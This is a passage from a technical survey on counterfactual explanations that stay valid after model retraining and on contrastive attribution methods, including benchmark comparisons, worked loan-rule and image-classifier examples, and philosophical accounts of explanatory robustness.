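Hamman and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks. Their guarantee allows any change to the weights, provided that the new models' outputs average to the current output at each point and vary little between models on realistic inputs. The condition on the average fails if the current model is unusual. For example, if the lender uses (1, 0) but retraining gives (½, ½) on average, the average output for (0.1, −1) is far from the current output. Marzari and colleagues prove that such guarantees do not automatically extend to bounded changes in the weights.

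### Asking retrained models directly

The alternative to assumptions about retraining is to retrain. In BetaRCE, by Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, the lender first says how it might retrain: with new random seeds, resampled data or different architectures, for example. It then trains $k$ such models and counts how many accept the candidate. If $a$ of them do, a Bayesian calculation with a neutral prior describes the true acceptance rate by the distribution

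$$\text{Beta}\bigl(\tfrac12+a,\;\tfrac12+k-a\bigr)$$

The candidate passes if the lower end of this distribution, say its 5th percentile, is at least a target $\delta$. Stępka and colleagues use 32 models and targets up to 0.9. The 5th percentile is about 0.94 if all 32 models accept the candidate and about 0.88 if one rejects it, so a target of 0.9 requires all 32 to accept. The sampling bound for APΔS is similar, since 32 successes out of 32 support a share of at least 0.91 at 95 per cent confidence. BetaRCE needs far fewer samples mainly because its guarantee is weaker.

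Starting from an existing counterfactual, BetaRCE tries random points at growing distances until one passes. It uses the same 32 models for every candidate, so the lender trains them only once. Reusing them weakens the guarantee somewhat, because a point selected for being valid on those 32 models is less likely to be valid on a 33rd than a point that was chosen in advance and passed the same test. On HELOC, with a target of 90 per cent, 88.0 per cent of checks on newly resampled models succeeded. Stępka and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to the confidence level, though the selection may have contributed.

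### One test for all the methods

Results from different papers are hard to compare. On diabetes data, Marzari and colleagues found that 14 per cent of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid after retraining, while Stępka and colleagues found about 41 per cent. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) reports 93 per cent, but counts only counterfactuals that were valid for the original model. The three teams also used different networks, settings and retrained models.

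Their September 2026 study put all the methods through one test. It covered four datasets: breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC. For each dataset they trained five small networks, generated counterfactuals with every method, and then checked those same counterfactuals against 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. No method had access to these versions while generating or tuning its counterfactuals. The kinds of change differ greatly in how many test predictions they alter:

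| Change | How the new models differ | Predictions altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training data resampled with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Different random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1, 5 or 10 per cent of labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight penalty | 3.10% |
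| Data addition | Extra data from a reserved pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1, 5 or 10 per cent of rows removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded perturbation | Random shifts of the weights, by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

ROAR, RNCE and APΔS guard against bounded perturbations, the mildest change in the table. Even an alteration of 5 per cent can invalidate counterfactuals, because they lie near the decision boundary, where models disagree most.

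The sixth robust method was RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse), which guards against shifts in the estimated distribution of the data near the boundary. The two baselines were Wachter and colleagues' method and the nearest training point that the model accepts. RobX ran with two stability thresholds: the median for accepted training points (balanced) and their 90th percentile (strict). For counterfactuals that the original network accepted, validity here is the share of checks passed across all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

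| Method | Breast tumours: validity, distance | HELOC: validity, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8%, 1.16 | 52.1%, 0.44 |
| Nearest training point | 94.8%, 1.55 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1%, 1.10 | 66.8%, 0.49 |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.9%, 1.23 | 92.7%, 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 0.96 |
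| RobX, strict | 100.0%, 2.62 | 100.0%, 1.37 |

APΔS had the worst failure, which the averages hide. On the tumour data, 94 per cent of its checks succeeded under bounded perturbations, but only 16 per cent did under a new architecture and 11 per cent under a new initialisation. For every dataset and kind of change, the success rate was at least 99.4 per cent for RobX, at least 95 per cent for RNCE and more than 91 per cent for BetaRCE.

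The size of the permitted weight changes probably explains much of the APΔS result. Kostrzewa and Zięba set this limit to the largest weight change they saw in ten brief updates, each a single pass through a reserved pool of data. For the tumour data, that pool held only 57 patients, so each update took eight steps in batches of up to eight. Their optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per step, which is consistent with the resulting limit of about 0.0075. The larger pools for wine and HELOC gave limits of 0.034 to 0.050, and about 95 per cent of the checks on those datasets succeeded overall. The limit therefore largely reflected the number of update steps rather than how differently a retrained model might behave.

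To find a realistic limit, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the weight changes between independently resampled and fully trained networks, and got values from 0.62 to 0.96. In a small trial with these limits, APΔS found no counterfactual for any input.

RNCE did well under retraining even though its certificates covered weight changes of only 0.005. Kostrzewa and Zięba rightly say that the certificate doesn't explain this. The reason seems to be that real data points are fairly safe unless they are right next to the boundary, and even a very small certificate excludes those. On HELOC, RNCE's counterfactuals were only about 10 per cent further away than the nearest training point, but they failed 0.8 per cent of checks rather than 16.9 per cent.

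### What a robustness score can hide

A method could get a perfect robustness score by answering only the easiest requests. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore also report coverage, the share of requests for which a method returns any candidate, and base validity, the share of those candidates that are valid under the original model. Multiplying the three scores gives the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual that is valid both before and after the model changes.

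This matters most for ROAR on the wine data. Its robustness score is 93.1 per cent, but the original network accepted only 72.8 per cent of its candidates, probably because the linear approximation misplaced the boundary. Its combined score is 67.8 per cent, lower than the 82.0 per cent for choosing the nearest accepted training point. On the tumour data, APΔS ran out of time on 9.6 per cent of requests, which lowers its score from 58.5 to 53.1 per cent.

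Distance should be reported with these figures too, because a lender could achieve high validity by telling everyone to imitate its safest customer. On all four datasets, the strict version of RobX was the most robust method and required the largest changes, while APΔS required the smallest. Raising RobX's threshold from balanced to strict barely improved validity but increased the distance on HELOC by more than 40 per cent.

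A person also can't tell from an average how likely their own advice is to stay valid. A score of 90 per cent could mean that each piece of advice stays valid after nine retrainings in ten, or that nine people in ten get advice that always stays valid and the tenth gets advice that never does.

The study tested small networks with two hidden layers on numerical tables with two classes, so its results don't cover images, text or large models. It also left out features that people can't change and did not score how realistic the counterfactuals were. More importantly for a lender, the training data always came from the same population. None of the eight changes resembles a recession, after which applicants with the same income and debt might default more often.

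### Advice that several good models accept

Sometimes the competing models exist at the same time. Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, imagines an applicant who needs another £5,000 of income under one model and another £15,000 under an equally accurate one. If both models favour higher incomes, advising £15,000 satisfies both, but she then has to earn £10,000 more than the first model requires because of a disagreement that has nothing to do with her.

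Kinjo treats each model's loss as a separate objective and looks for Pareto improvements, changes that help under at least one model and hurt under none. An evolutionary algorithm searches within a distance limit and keeps the candidates that no other candidate improves on in this sense, and the user picks one. This suits Kinjo's applications, where the aim is to raise a predicted quantity, but it is too weak for a loan. In the two-field example, (0.1, −1) raises the score under (1, 0) and leaves it at −1 under (0, 1), so it counts as a Pareto improvement even though the second model still rejects the application.

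A stricter requirement is that the advice works for every model in the set. Kinjo reports that Leofante and colleagues found exact methods for this, but only for neural networks whose weights are known. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes work that represents the Rashomon set as an ellipsoid and gives provable guarantees over it. An ellipsoid seems better than a box because it can be long in a direction where the weights can shift without loss of accuracy, as from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and narrow in the directions where accuracy would suffer.

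Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, combine an ensemble with a generative model. Their method, CROCE, trains 40 models on resampled data and records the average probability $s$ that they give to each training point. It then trains a normalising flow, a network that estimates how common an input is, to do so separately for each level of $s$. To generate advice, it solves

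$$\min_{x',\,s\ge\gamma}\;\|x'-x\|_1+\alpha\bigl[\tau-\log p(x'\mid s)\bigr]^+$$

The first term keeps the advice close. The second penalises points that are rarer than a threshold $\tau$ among inputs with consensus $s$, and is zero for all others. The user raises $\gamma$ to demand more agreement, without retraining anything. On HELOC, they checked the advice for a small neural network against 30 models trained on separate data:

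| Method | Still valid | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| RobX, lowest workable threshold | 78.6% | 1.39 |
| BetaRCE, target 0.9 | 79.2% | 1.86 |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 97.7% | 3.25 |
| RobX, highest workable threshold | 96.8% | 3.35 |

Among the most robust methods, CROCE is slightly ahead of RobX, while the methods that suggest smaller changes to the input lose a fifth of their validity. RobX's 78.6 per cent is lower than its near-perfect result in the unified evaluation, but that result depended on a demanding threshold and milder retraining. The unified evaluation did not include CROCE.

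CROCE has no formal guarantee, as Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe $\gamma$ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but it is a minimum average probability. If 60 per cent of the models give a point a probability of 1 for the target class and the rest give it 0.25, the average is 0.7, although 40 per cent of the models do not assign the point to that class. The search also relies on the flow to have learned where the 40 models agree, and never runs them on the counterfactual it returns. Doing so would add a check that takes little computation.

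### When should advice expire?

Dutta and colleagues want counterfactual advice to stay valid after small changes to the model, such as retraining on similar data. They accept that a drastic change, such as an economic shift that alters who repays loans, may call for different advice.

Whether a counterfactual should stay valid also depends on why the model changed, not just how much. One of Upadhyay and colleagues' tests uses two versions of the German Credit dataset, the second of which corrects coding errors in the first. They count advice from the old model as successful if following it leads to approval under the new one. But if the advice depended on a miscoded field, the lender has good reason to withdraw it, however small the correction.

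Whether the lender has learned anything relevant matters more than whether the counterfactual stays valid. In the earlier case, an applicant reaches the advised income, but the new model gives debt more weight and refuses her. If recent defaults showed that debt is riskier than the lender had thought, the refusal reflects evidence about people like her. If the new weight came from a different random seed and the model predicts no better than the old one, she was refused because of chance in training, not because of anything about her. The lender can roughly distinguish the two cases by comparing both models on recent loans not used to train either one.

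Even when a model change is justified, it is still unclear whether the lender or the applicant should bear the burden. Under robust advice, the applicant has to do more so that the lender is free to retrain. On HELOC, the balanced version of RobX required more than twice the change that Wachter and colleagues' method did. The lender could instead give the applicant the less demanding advice and honour it after retraining. Dutta and colleagues consider keeping a record of past counterfactuals and accepting anyone who reaches one, but they object that this takes a lot of storage and is unfair to a nearly identical applicant who never received the advice.

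The storage objection seems weak for a lender, which presumably keeps its applications on file. The fairness objection is more serious, but it applies only if the lender honours the advice for named individuals. Whatever the law requires, a lender could spend, say, six months after each model change approving anyone whom either the old or the new model accepts. Applicants with the same finances would then get the same decision, and an applicant would know how long she had to act. The lender would bear the cost of some loans that its better model would have refused, and that cost would be highest where the old advice was worst.

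## How is a contrast built into an attribution, and what does it change?

An attribution need not have a foil, whereas a counterfactual always has one because it must reach a different output. This made no difference in the loan example, because with two classes the logit is already the difference between the scores for approval and refusal. With more classes, software often attributes only the predicted class's logit, which may not explain why the network predicted that class rather than a particular alternative.

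Suppose a network labels pictures as cat, dog or lizard by looking for fur and whiskers. Fur adds 5 to both the cat logit and the dog logit, whiskers add 1 to the cat logit only, and the lizard logit is always 3. A picture with both features has logits of 6, 5 and 3, which give "cat" a probability of 71 per cent and "dog" 26 per cent. With a baseline of neither feature, the attributions are:

| Quantity explained | Fur | Whiskers |
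|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 5 | 1 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 0 | 1 |
| Cat logit minus lizard logit | 5 | 1 |

Fur dominates the attribution of the cat logit, but it doesn't explain why the network chose cat rather than dog, because the cat logit would still exceed the dog logit by 1 without it. If the foil is lizard instead, fur is the main reason the network chose cat.

Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are linear in the model, so their contrastive attributions are just one logit's attributions minus the other's, as long as both use the same background.

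### A probability already contains a contrast

The gradient of a softmax probability turns out to be contrastive too. Differentiating the probability $p_t$ of a class $t$ gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t\Bigl(\nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Bigr) = p_t \sum_{s \neq t} p_s\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_s)$$

where the second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Each term is the gradient of a logit difference, weighted by the probability of the foil $s$. Taking out the common factor leaves

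$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla z_s\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

In the example, dog gets a weight of 0.88 and lizard 0.12, so the expression in brackets is 5 − 0.88 × 5 = 0.6 for fur and 1 for whiskers. Taking the gradient of the probability therefore contrasts cat with all the other classes and gives the most likely alternatives the most weight. The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it makes attributions of a probability shrink when the network is confident.

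In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) propose the expression in brackets as a general recipe for contrastive explanations. They show that for many methods that pass the output back through the network, explaining this expression matches explaining the probability. They also complain that researchers and software often confuse explanations of logits with explanations of probabilities.

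### A term that every logit shares

Explaining a single logit has a further problem. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_t$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. The difference between two logits doesn't change, because $g$ cancels out. Suppose we subtract 10 from all three logits whenever the picture contains fur. The network still gives every picture the same probabilities, and the attributions of cat minus dog are still 0 and 1, but the attribution of fur for the cat logit goes from 5 to −5.

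Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the total activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps of the logits, which were meant to locate a football, then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, while maps of the probabilities didn't change.

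Reward models, which score a language model's answers, are a similar case. They usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) notes that a score has no clear meaning outside such a comparison.

Logit gradients usually look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical the input is of its class. Gradient maps improved when they trained networks to make this implicit measure fit the data better, and deteriorated when they made it fit worse. A plain attribution may therefore show what makes a picture look like a typical cat. That is reasonable to want to know, but fur would still rank high even though many other animals have it.

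Contrast removes only the arbitrariness caused by the shared term. The loan logit was already a difference, yet its attributions reversed when the lender changed the baseline. Attribution can still be divided in any proportion between two identical income fields, and a logit difference can have ripples as steep as those of the sine function. With more than two classes, someone also has to choose which class to use as the foil.

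### How much the map changes

Wang and Wang tested their method on photographs of 200 bird species, among other data. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated part of this work in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They kept only the regions that a map marked as favouring the second most likely species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the top two species' combined probability. The share rose from 29 per cent to 46 per cent with plain Grad-CAM maps and to 76 per cent with contrastive ones.

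Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results in their reproduction, but they had to correct an equation and a setting, and their maps had much larger negative areas than the originals. They point out that the results are unsurprising, because the tests measure the probabilities that the contrastive maps explain.

These tests used only images for which the second species had a probability above 10 per cent. For the other images, the contrastive and plain maps marked nearly the same regions as favouring the top species. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when no single alternative stands out, the attributions of the many unlikely classes tend to cancel out. They also found that classes with higher logits tend to have larger gradients, so the top class dominates the subtraction.

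*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in text. For classifiers that sort reviews by sentiment, contrastive and plain attributions correlated above 0.99. This is probably because softmax training with two classes pushes the logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so one logit ends up close to the negative of the other. For biographies from five medical occupations, the rank correlation was about 0.9 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. With RoBERTa in particular, the two kinds of attribution were more alike when the model's confidence was higher.

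Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that showed a person's occupation. On average, people marked eight words without a foil and four with one. In a surgeon's biography, for example, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Like fur in the cat example, a medical degree doesn't help distinguish the two options, since it fits a physician equally well.

### Citing what is absent

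A contrast can also depend on something that the input lacks, which attributions with a baseline of zero can't show. In *Explanations Based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) searched for two small sets of features: pertinent positives, which are present and enough to produce the classification, and pertinent negatives, which are absent and would change the classification if added. In their medical example, a patient's cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the diagnosis is flu because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up phlegm.

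A set of pertinent negatives is in effect a counterfactual that can only add features to the input, so the smallest such set is as fragile as other closest counterfactuals.

### Subtracting probabilities can hide the contrast

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, studied systems that translate English speech into languages with grammatical gender. A speaker who says "I was curious" becomes *curiosa* or *curioso* in Italian, depending on gender, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the sound decided the ending. They masked parts of the recording and measured how the probabilities of the chosen word $t$ and the foil $f$ changed. With $p$ for a probability before masking and $\tilde p$ for the same probability afterwards, they compared two scores:

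$$\text{difference} = \bigl(p(t)-\tilde p(t)\bigr) - \bigl(p(f)-\tilde p(f)\bigr)$$

$$\text{relative} = r-\tilde r, \qquad r = \frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}$$

Here $r$ is the chosen word's share of the two words' combined probability before masking, and $\tilde r$ is its share afterwards.

On translations into French, the difference score gave nearly the same maps as a plain attribution of the chosen word, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was only 0.33 for the relative score.

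Suppose, for example, that *curiosa* has a probability of 0.6 and *curioso* 0.002. Masking the word "curious" halves both probabilities, while masking a cue to the speaker's gender changes them to 0.45 and 0.15.

| Part masked | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "curious" | 0.299 | 0 |
| The cue to gender | 0.298 | 0.247 |

In the difference score, halving a large probability counts as much as shifting probability from one form to the other, so the score doesn't distinguish these effects. The relative score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If each word is a single token, this ratio is $e^{z_t - z_f}$, so the relative score and the logit difference measure the same contrast. Subtracting probabilities also removes any shared term, but it doesn't isolate what distinguishes the fact from the foil.

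Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring parts of the sound. With the difference score, deleting 2 per cent stopped the system from producing either form in over 80 per cent of cases. With the relative score, the system still produced one of the forms in more than 30 per cent of cases after 20 per cent was deleted. Among the cases where the system still produced one of the forms, deleting the top 5 per cent changed more than 70 per cent of feminine forms to masculine, but the share of masculine forms that changed to feminine levelled off at about 30 per cent.

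This asymmetry may come from the translation system rather than the attribution method. Conti and colleagues suggest that the system uses the masculine by default because its training data had twice as many male speakers as female ones, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the system often produces a masculine form because the audio lacks a feminine cue, and deleting sound can't show that a cue was missing.

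### Why a language model chose the wrong token

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so a plain attribution mixes the reasons for many choices. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain attributions usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive attribution, which explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", highlights "dog". In a study, contrastive explanations slightly improved ten graduate students' predictions of which of two words the model had preferred. Accuracy was 65.6 per cent with contrastive gradients, 64.0 with plain gradients and 61.4 with no explanation.

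In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the approach to investigate why Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters failed at standard tasks. They attributed the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a right one, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. A positive score means that a word in the prompt favoured the wrong token, and a negative score that it favoured the right one.

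The hardest step was finding the two tokens, the wrong one and its foil. Four language models each marked the first token where the answer went wrong, and people checked any token that at least two models had marked. The foil had to return the answer to a correct path when it replaced the wrong token. The researchers looked for a foil among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among a larger model's ten most likely, and chose one by hand if neither list had one. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1.

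| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |

About two thirds of all failures on GAIA2 and IFEval were excluded because they had no suitable foil. The method therefore applies mainly to failures that depend on a single token, which are also the ones it is most likely to explain.

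Among the clean cases, the attributions of the prompt's words revealed a recognisable problem in most failures on every benchmark except MATH. In one case, the smallest model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the error, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Giving too little weight to a relevant word in this way was the most common pattern. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the attributions through the layers. For example, the attributions did not show why a model calculating $1.0175^{20}$ continued "1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1.

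These diagnoses depend on people's judgement of which words should have mattered. Two annotators at first agreed in only 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, about whether the attributions explained a failure. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on programming failures reached 88 per cent.

A masking test gives more direct evidence. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens made the model stop choosing the wrong token in all 60 failures, and took an average of 1.7 tokens. Plain gradients took an average of 3.7 and didn't work in a few cases. The test counted a switch to any other token as a success, even if it wasn't the right one.

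### How much depends on the foil?

Changing the foil can completely change the attribution, as it does for fur when lizard replaces dog. In Yin and Neubig's example, replacing the foil "crying" with "walking" shifts the emphasis from "dog" to "stop". Neither attribution is wrong, because each explains a different contrast. For any method that allows subtraction, the attributions must also be consistent with each other, so the attribution of cat minus lizard equals that of cat minus dog plus that of dog minus lizard.

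Foils that differ from the chosen word in the same respect tend to bring out the same evidence. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by the explanations they produced. When the chosen word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. The choice of feminine foil may therefore matter little when explaining why GPT-2 chose a masculine pronoun.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of foil matters by trying three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. They conclude that their qualitative findings are stable and that future work could relax the strict rule for choosing foils.

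The evidence for this is limited. All the comparisons for a given failure use the same wrong token, so one of the two logits in each difference never changes. The other foils were also plausible alternatives at the same point in the answer, and may have differed from the error in similar ways. More importantly, the test covered only tokens that favoured the error. The study's most common diagnosis was that a relevant word did too little to oppose the error. Testing whether that diagnosis holds for other foils would require comparing the negative scores across foils.

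## When is an explanation both contrastive and robust, rather than merely precise?

A foil settles which question an explanation answers, but not how widely the answer holds. The loan rule, which approves when income minus half of debt is at least 30, shows the difference. Suppose our applicant's income of 38 and debt of 20 are rounded, and her exact figures are 37.912 and 20.344. The lender could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

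| Explanation | Foil | Debts for which it is true | Raise needed at an income of 38 and a debt of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An income of 37.912 and a debt of 20.344 gave a score of 27.74" | None | 20.344 | None stated |
| "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan" | Approval | Up to 20 | 2 |
| "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" | Approval | Up to 40 | 12 |
| "With an income of 30 plus half your debt you would have got the loan" | Approval | Any | 2 |

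The score of 27.74 is exact, but the applicant can't tell from it what would have got her the loan. Telling her she needed an income of 40 would answer that question, but not quite correctly, because with her exact debt that income gives a score of 29.83, which is still too low. An income of 50 would be enough even if her debt almost doubled, but it requires a raise six times as large. The formula works for any debt and gives an income no higher than the rule requires.

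### Five dimensions of explanatory power

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, distinguish five ways in which one explanation can be better than another:

- Non-sensitivity is how well the explanatory relationship holds up when background conditions change.
- Precision is how finely the explanation specifies the thing it explains, and therefore the foil.
- Factual accuracy is how closely it keeps to the facts instead of idealising them.
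- Degree of integration is how well it fits with, and extends to, other things we know.
- Cognitive salience is how easily a person can grasp it.

In *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, Marchionni and Ylikoski say that to understand something is to be able to work out correctly what would happen if things were different. This view underlies all five dimensions, which Ylikoski and Kuorikoski say often conflict.

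Non-sensitivity and precision can conflict even in the loan rule, because a finer foil generally makes an explanation depend on more background conditions. An applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 10 scores 20. Her income explains why the model refused rather than approved her, whatever her debt is, because debt can only lower a score. But her income alone doesn't explain why she scored 20 rather than 21, because that also depends on her debt being 10 rather than 8.

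Ylikoski and Kuorikoski call one explanation strictly less sensitive than another if it holds up better under at least one change in the background and worse under none. If we consider only changes in debt, "an income of 50" is strictly less sensitive than "an income of 40". Often, though, neither explanation is strictly less sensitive than the other. On the form with two copies of the same income, raising both slightly holds up better if the weights shift, but raising one a lot holds up better if the threshold rises. So we can't always rank two counterfactuals by robustness without deciding which changes matter more.

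Precision here means being specific about what is to be explained. Lee and Ross (2026), in *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective*, also want precise targets, and cite Ernest Nagel's complaint that "Why do humans have lungs?" is ambiguous because it could be about evolution or physiology. "Why did the model refuse her?" is similarly ambiguous, since it could be about which inputs mattered or about how training produced a model that weighs them this way.

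*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which concerns research into the inner workings of networks, uses "precise" in yet another sense. A precise explanation narrows down what we should expect to observe, as measured by the expected log-likelihood of the data if the explanation is true. An explanation that leaves two outcomes equally likely scores log ½, or about −0.69, and one that allows only one outcome scores 0, the maximum. That outcome might still be wrong, so the framework scores accuracy separately, by how probable the explanation made the data that actually occurred.

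The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees with Lee and Ross about whether more detail makes an explanation better, other things being equal. Sober thinks that low-level detail does explain, even when it is more than we want to hear. Lee and Ross argue that scientists rightly stop at the level that gives them control over what they want to explain. For example, epidemiologists explain measles by a virus rather than by the physics of its particles, because no known lower-level factor gives better control of the disease across a population. Control isn't the only reason for wanting an explanation, but it is usually the applicant's reason, so a complete list of a network's weights would be accurate but useless to her.

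Replacing exact feature values with ranges can improve an explanation. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) applies LIME to a decision tree that identifies which of twelve medieval copyists wrote part of the Avila Bible. In one example whose correct explanation can be read off the tree, overwriting three random features with an impossible value raised LIME's fit to the tree's output from 0.13 to 0.39, even though LIME got the direction of some features wrong. With ranges in place of exact values, the fit was only 0.09, but the explanation agreed better with the tree's real rules than the one from the overwritten features. It also applied to more cases, because many inputs fall in the same ranges. This is only one example, but it shows that an explanation can fit better locally and still be wrong.

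### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, asks why some causes seem better than others as explanations of the same event. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and it shatters, the rock is an obvious cause. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, but it is odd to say that scratching her nose broke the bottle. Rocks break bottles in many circumstances, whereas this scratch would not have led to the bottle breaking if Billy had been away.

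A causal claim of this kind involves two conditionals: if the cause occurs, the effect occurs, and if the cause doesn't occur, neither does the effect. Woodward argues that people care mainly about whether the first is insensitive. He leaves open whether sensitive relationships fail to be causal, as some people may think, or are merely misleading or shallow, as others may.

In the loan example, the factual conditional is "with an income of 38, the model refuses the applicant", which holds for every debt above 16. The counterfactual conditional is "with an income of 40, the model approves her", which holds for every debt up to 20. Raising her income from 38 to 40 therefore changes the decision only if her debt is above 16 and no more than 20. If the counterfactual income is 50 instead, the upper limit rises to 40.

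Recourse seems to reverse Woodward's priorities. An applicant who only wants to know why the model refused her should care most about how stable the refusal was, but one who is going to act on the advice needs the approval to be stable. Methods for robust counterfactuals mostly protect the approval. Jiang and colleagues' stricter condition also protects the refusal, because it requires every changed network to still reject the original input.

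An explanation can also look insensitive only because we counted the wrong changes. The rock would still have broken the bottle if somebody in Chicago hadn't sneezed, and an income of 40 would still get the loan if the applicant had typed her form in another font. Woodward therefore gives most weight to changes that are relevant and don't depart too far from what happened. This standard is vague, but any formula for robustness requires us to choose which changes to count. For instance, APΔS looked robust or fragile on the tumour data depending on whether the changes were small random shifts in the weights or real retraining.

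### Breadth and guidance

An income of 50 and the formula "30 plus half your debt" both avoid the weakness of "an income of 40", but in different ways. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues. One generalisation is broader than another if it holds in all the same circumstances and some others. It is more guiding if it states a condition that the other needs but leaves out.

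Their example of breadth is a gene that makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only where people can afford it and have somewhere to jump, whereas "the gene causes risk-taking" is true there and in many other places. For guidance, they compare "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease". Low-density cholesterol is the only harmful kind, so both relationships hold in the same cases, but only someone who has the second statement knows which cases those are.

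The lender can likewise add breadth or guidance. Raising the advised income from 40 to 50 adds breadth, but the applicant then has to earn more. Adding "as long as your debt is no more than 20" adds guidance while keeping the advised income at 40. The full formula has as much as possible of both. Blanchard and colleagues note that the distinction disappears for generalisations without exceptions, and the formula has no exceptions for this one model.

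Ylikoski and Kuorikoski can be read as recognising only breadth, since an explanation is less sensitive, in their sense, when it gives the same answer in more circumstances. "An income of 40, if your debt is at most 20" would then be no better than "an income of 40". But the first explanation is clearly better for an applicant who is about to borrow more.

Much of the work on robust counterfactuals divides in the same way. Moving a counterfactual further past the decision boundary adds breadth, while certifying that the existing counterfactual survives any change of up to 0.05 in the weights adds guidance. But a condition helps only people who can check it. The applicant knows her debt but can't find out how far the lender's weights have moved, so an expiry date would be more useful to her than the certificate.

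Guidance is also hard to give when the conditions are irregular. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with one variant of a gene. It cures some patients with the other variant and harms the rest, depending on details too fine to describe. Recommending the treatment only for the first variant is safe but leaves out people it would have cured, while recommending it for everybody cures them but harms others. Blanchard and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether one cares more about the benefits or the harms. A network can be just as irregular, in which case a lender has to limit its advice to the region where the network is predictable, even though easier routes to approval exist outside it.

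### What fixes an output and what can flip it

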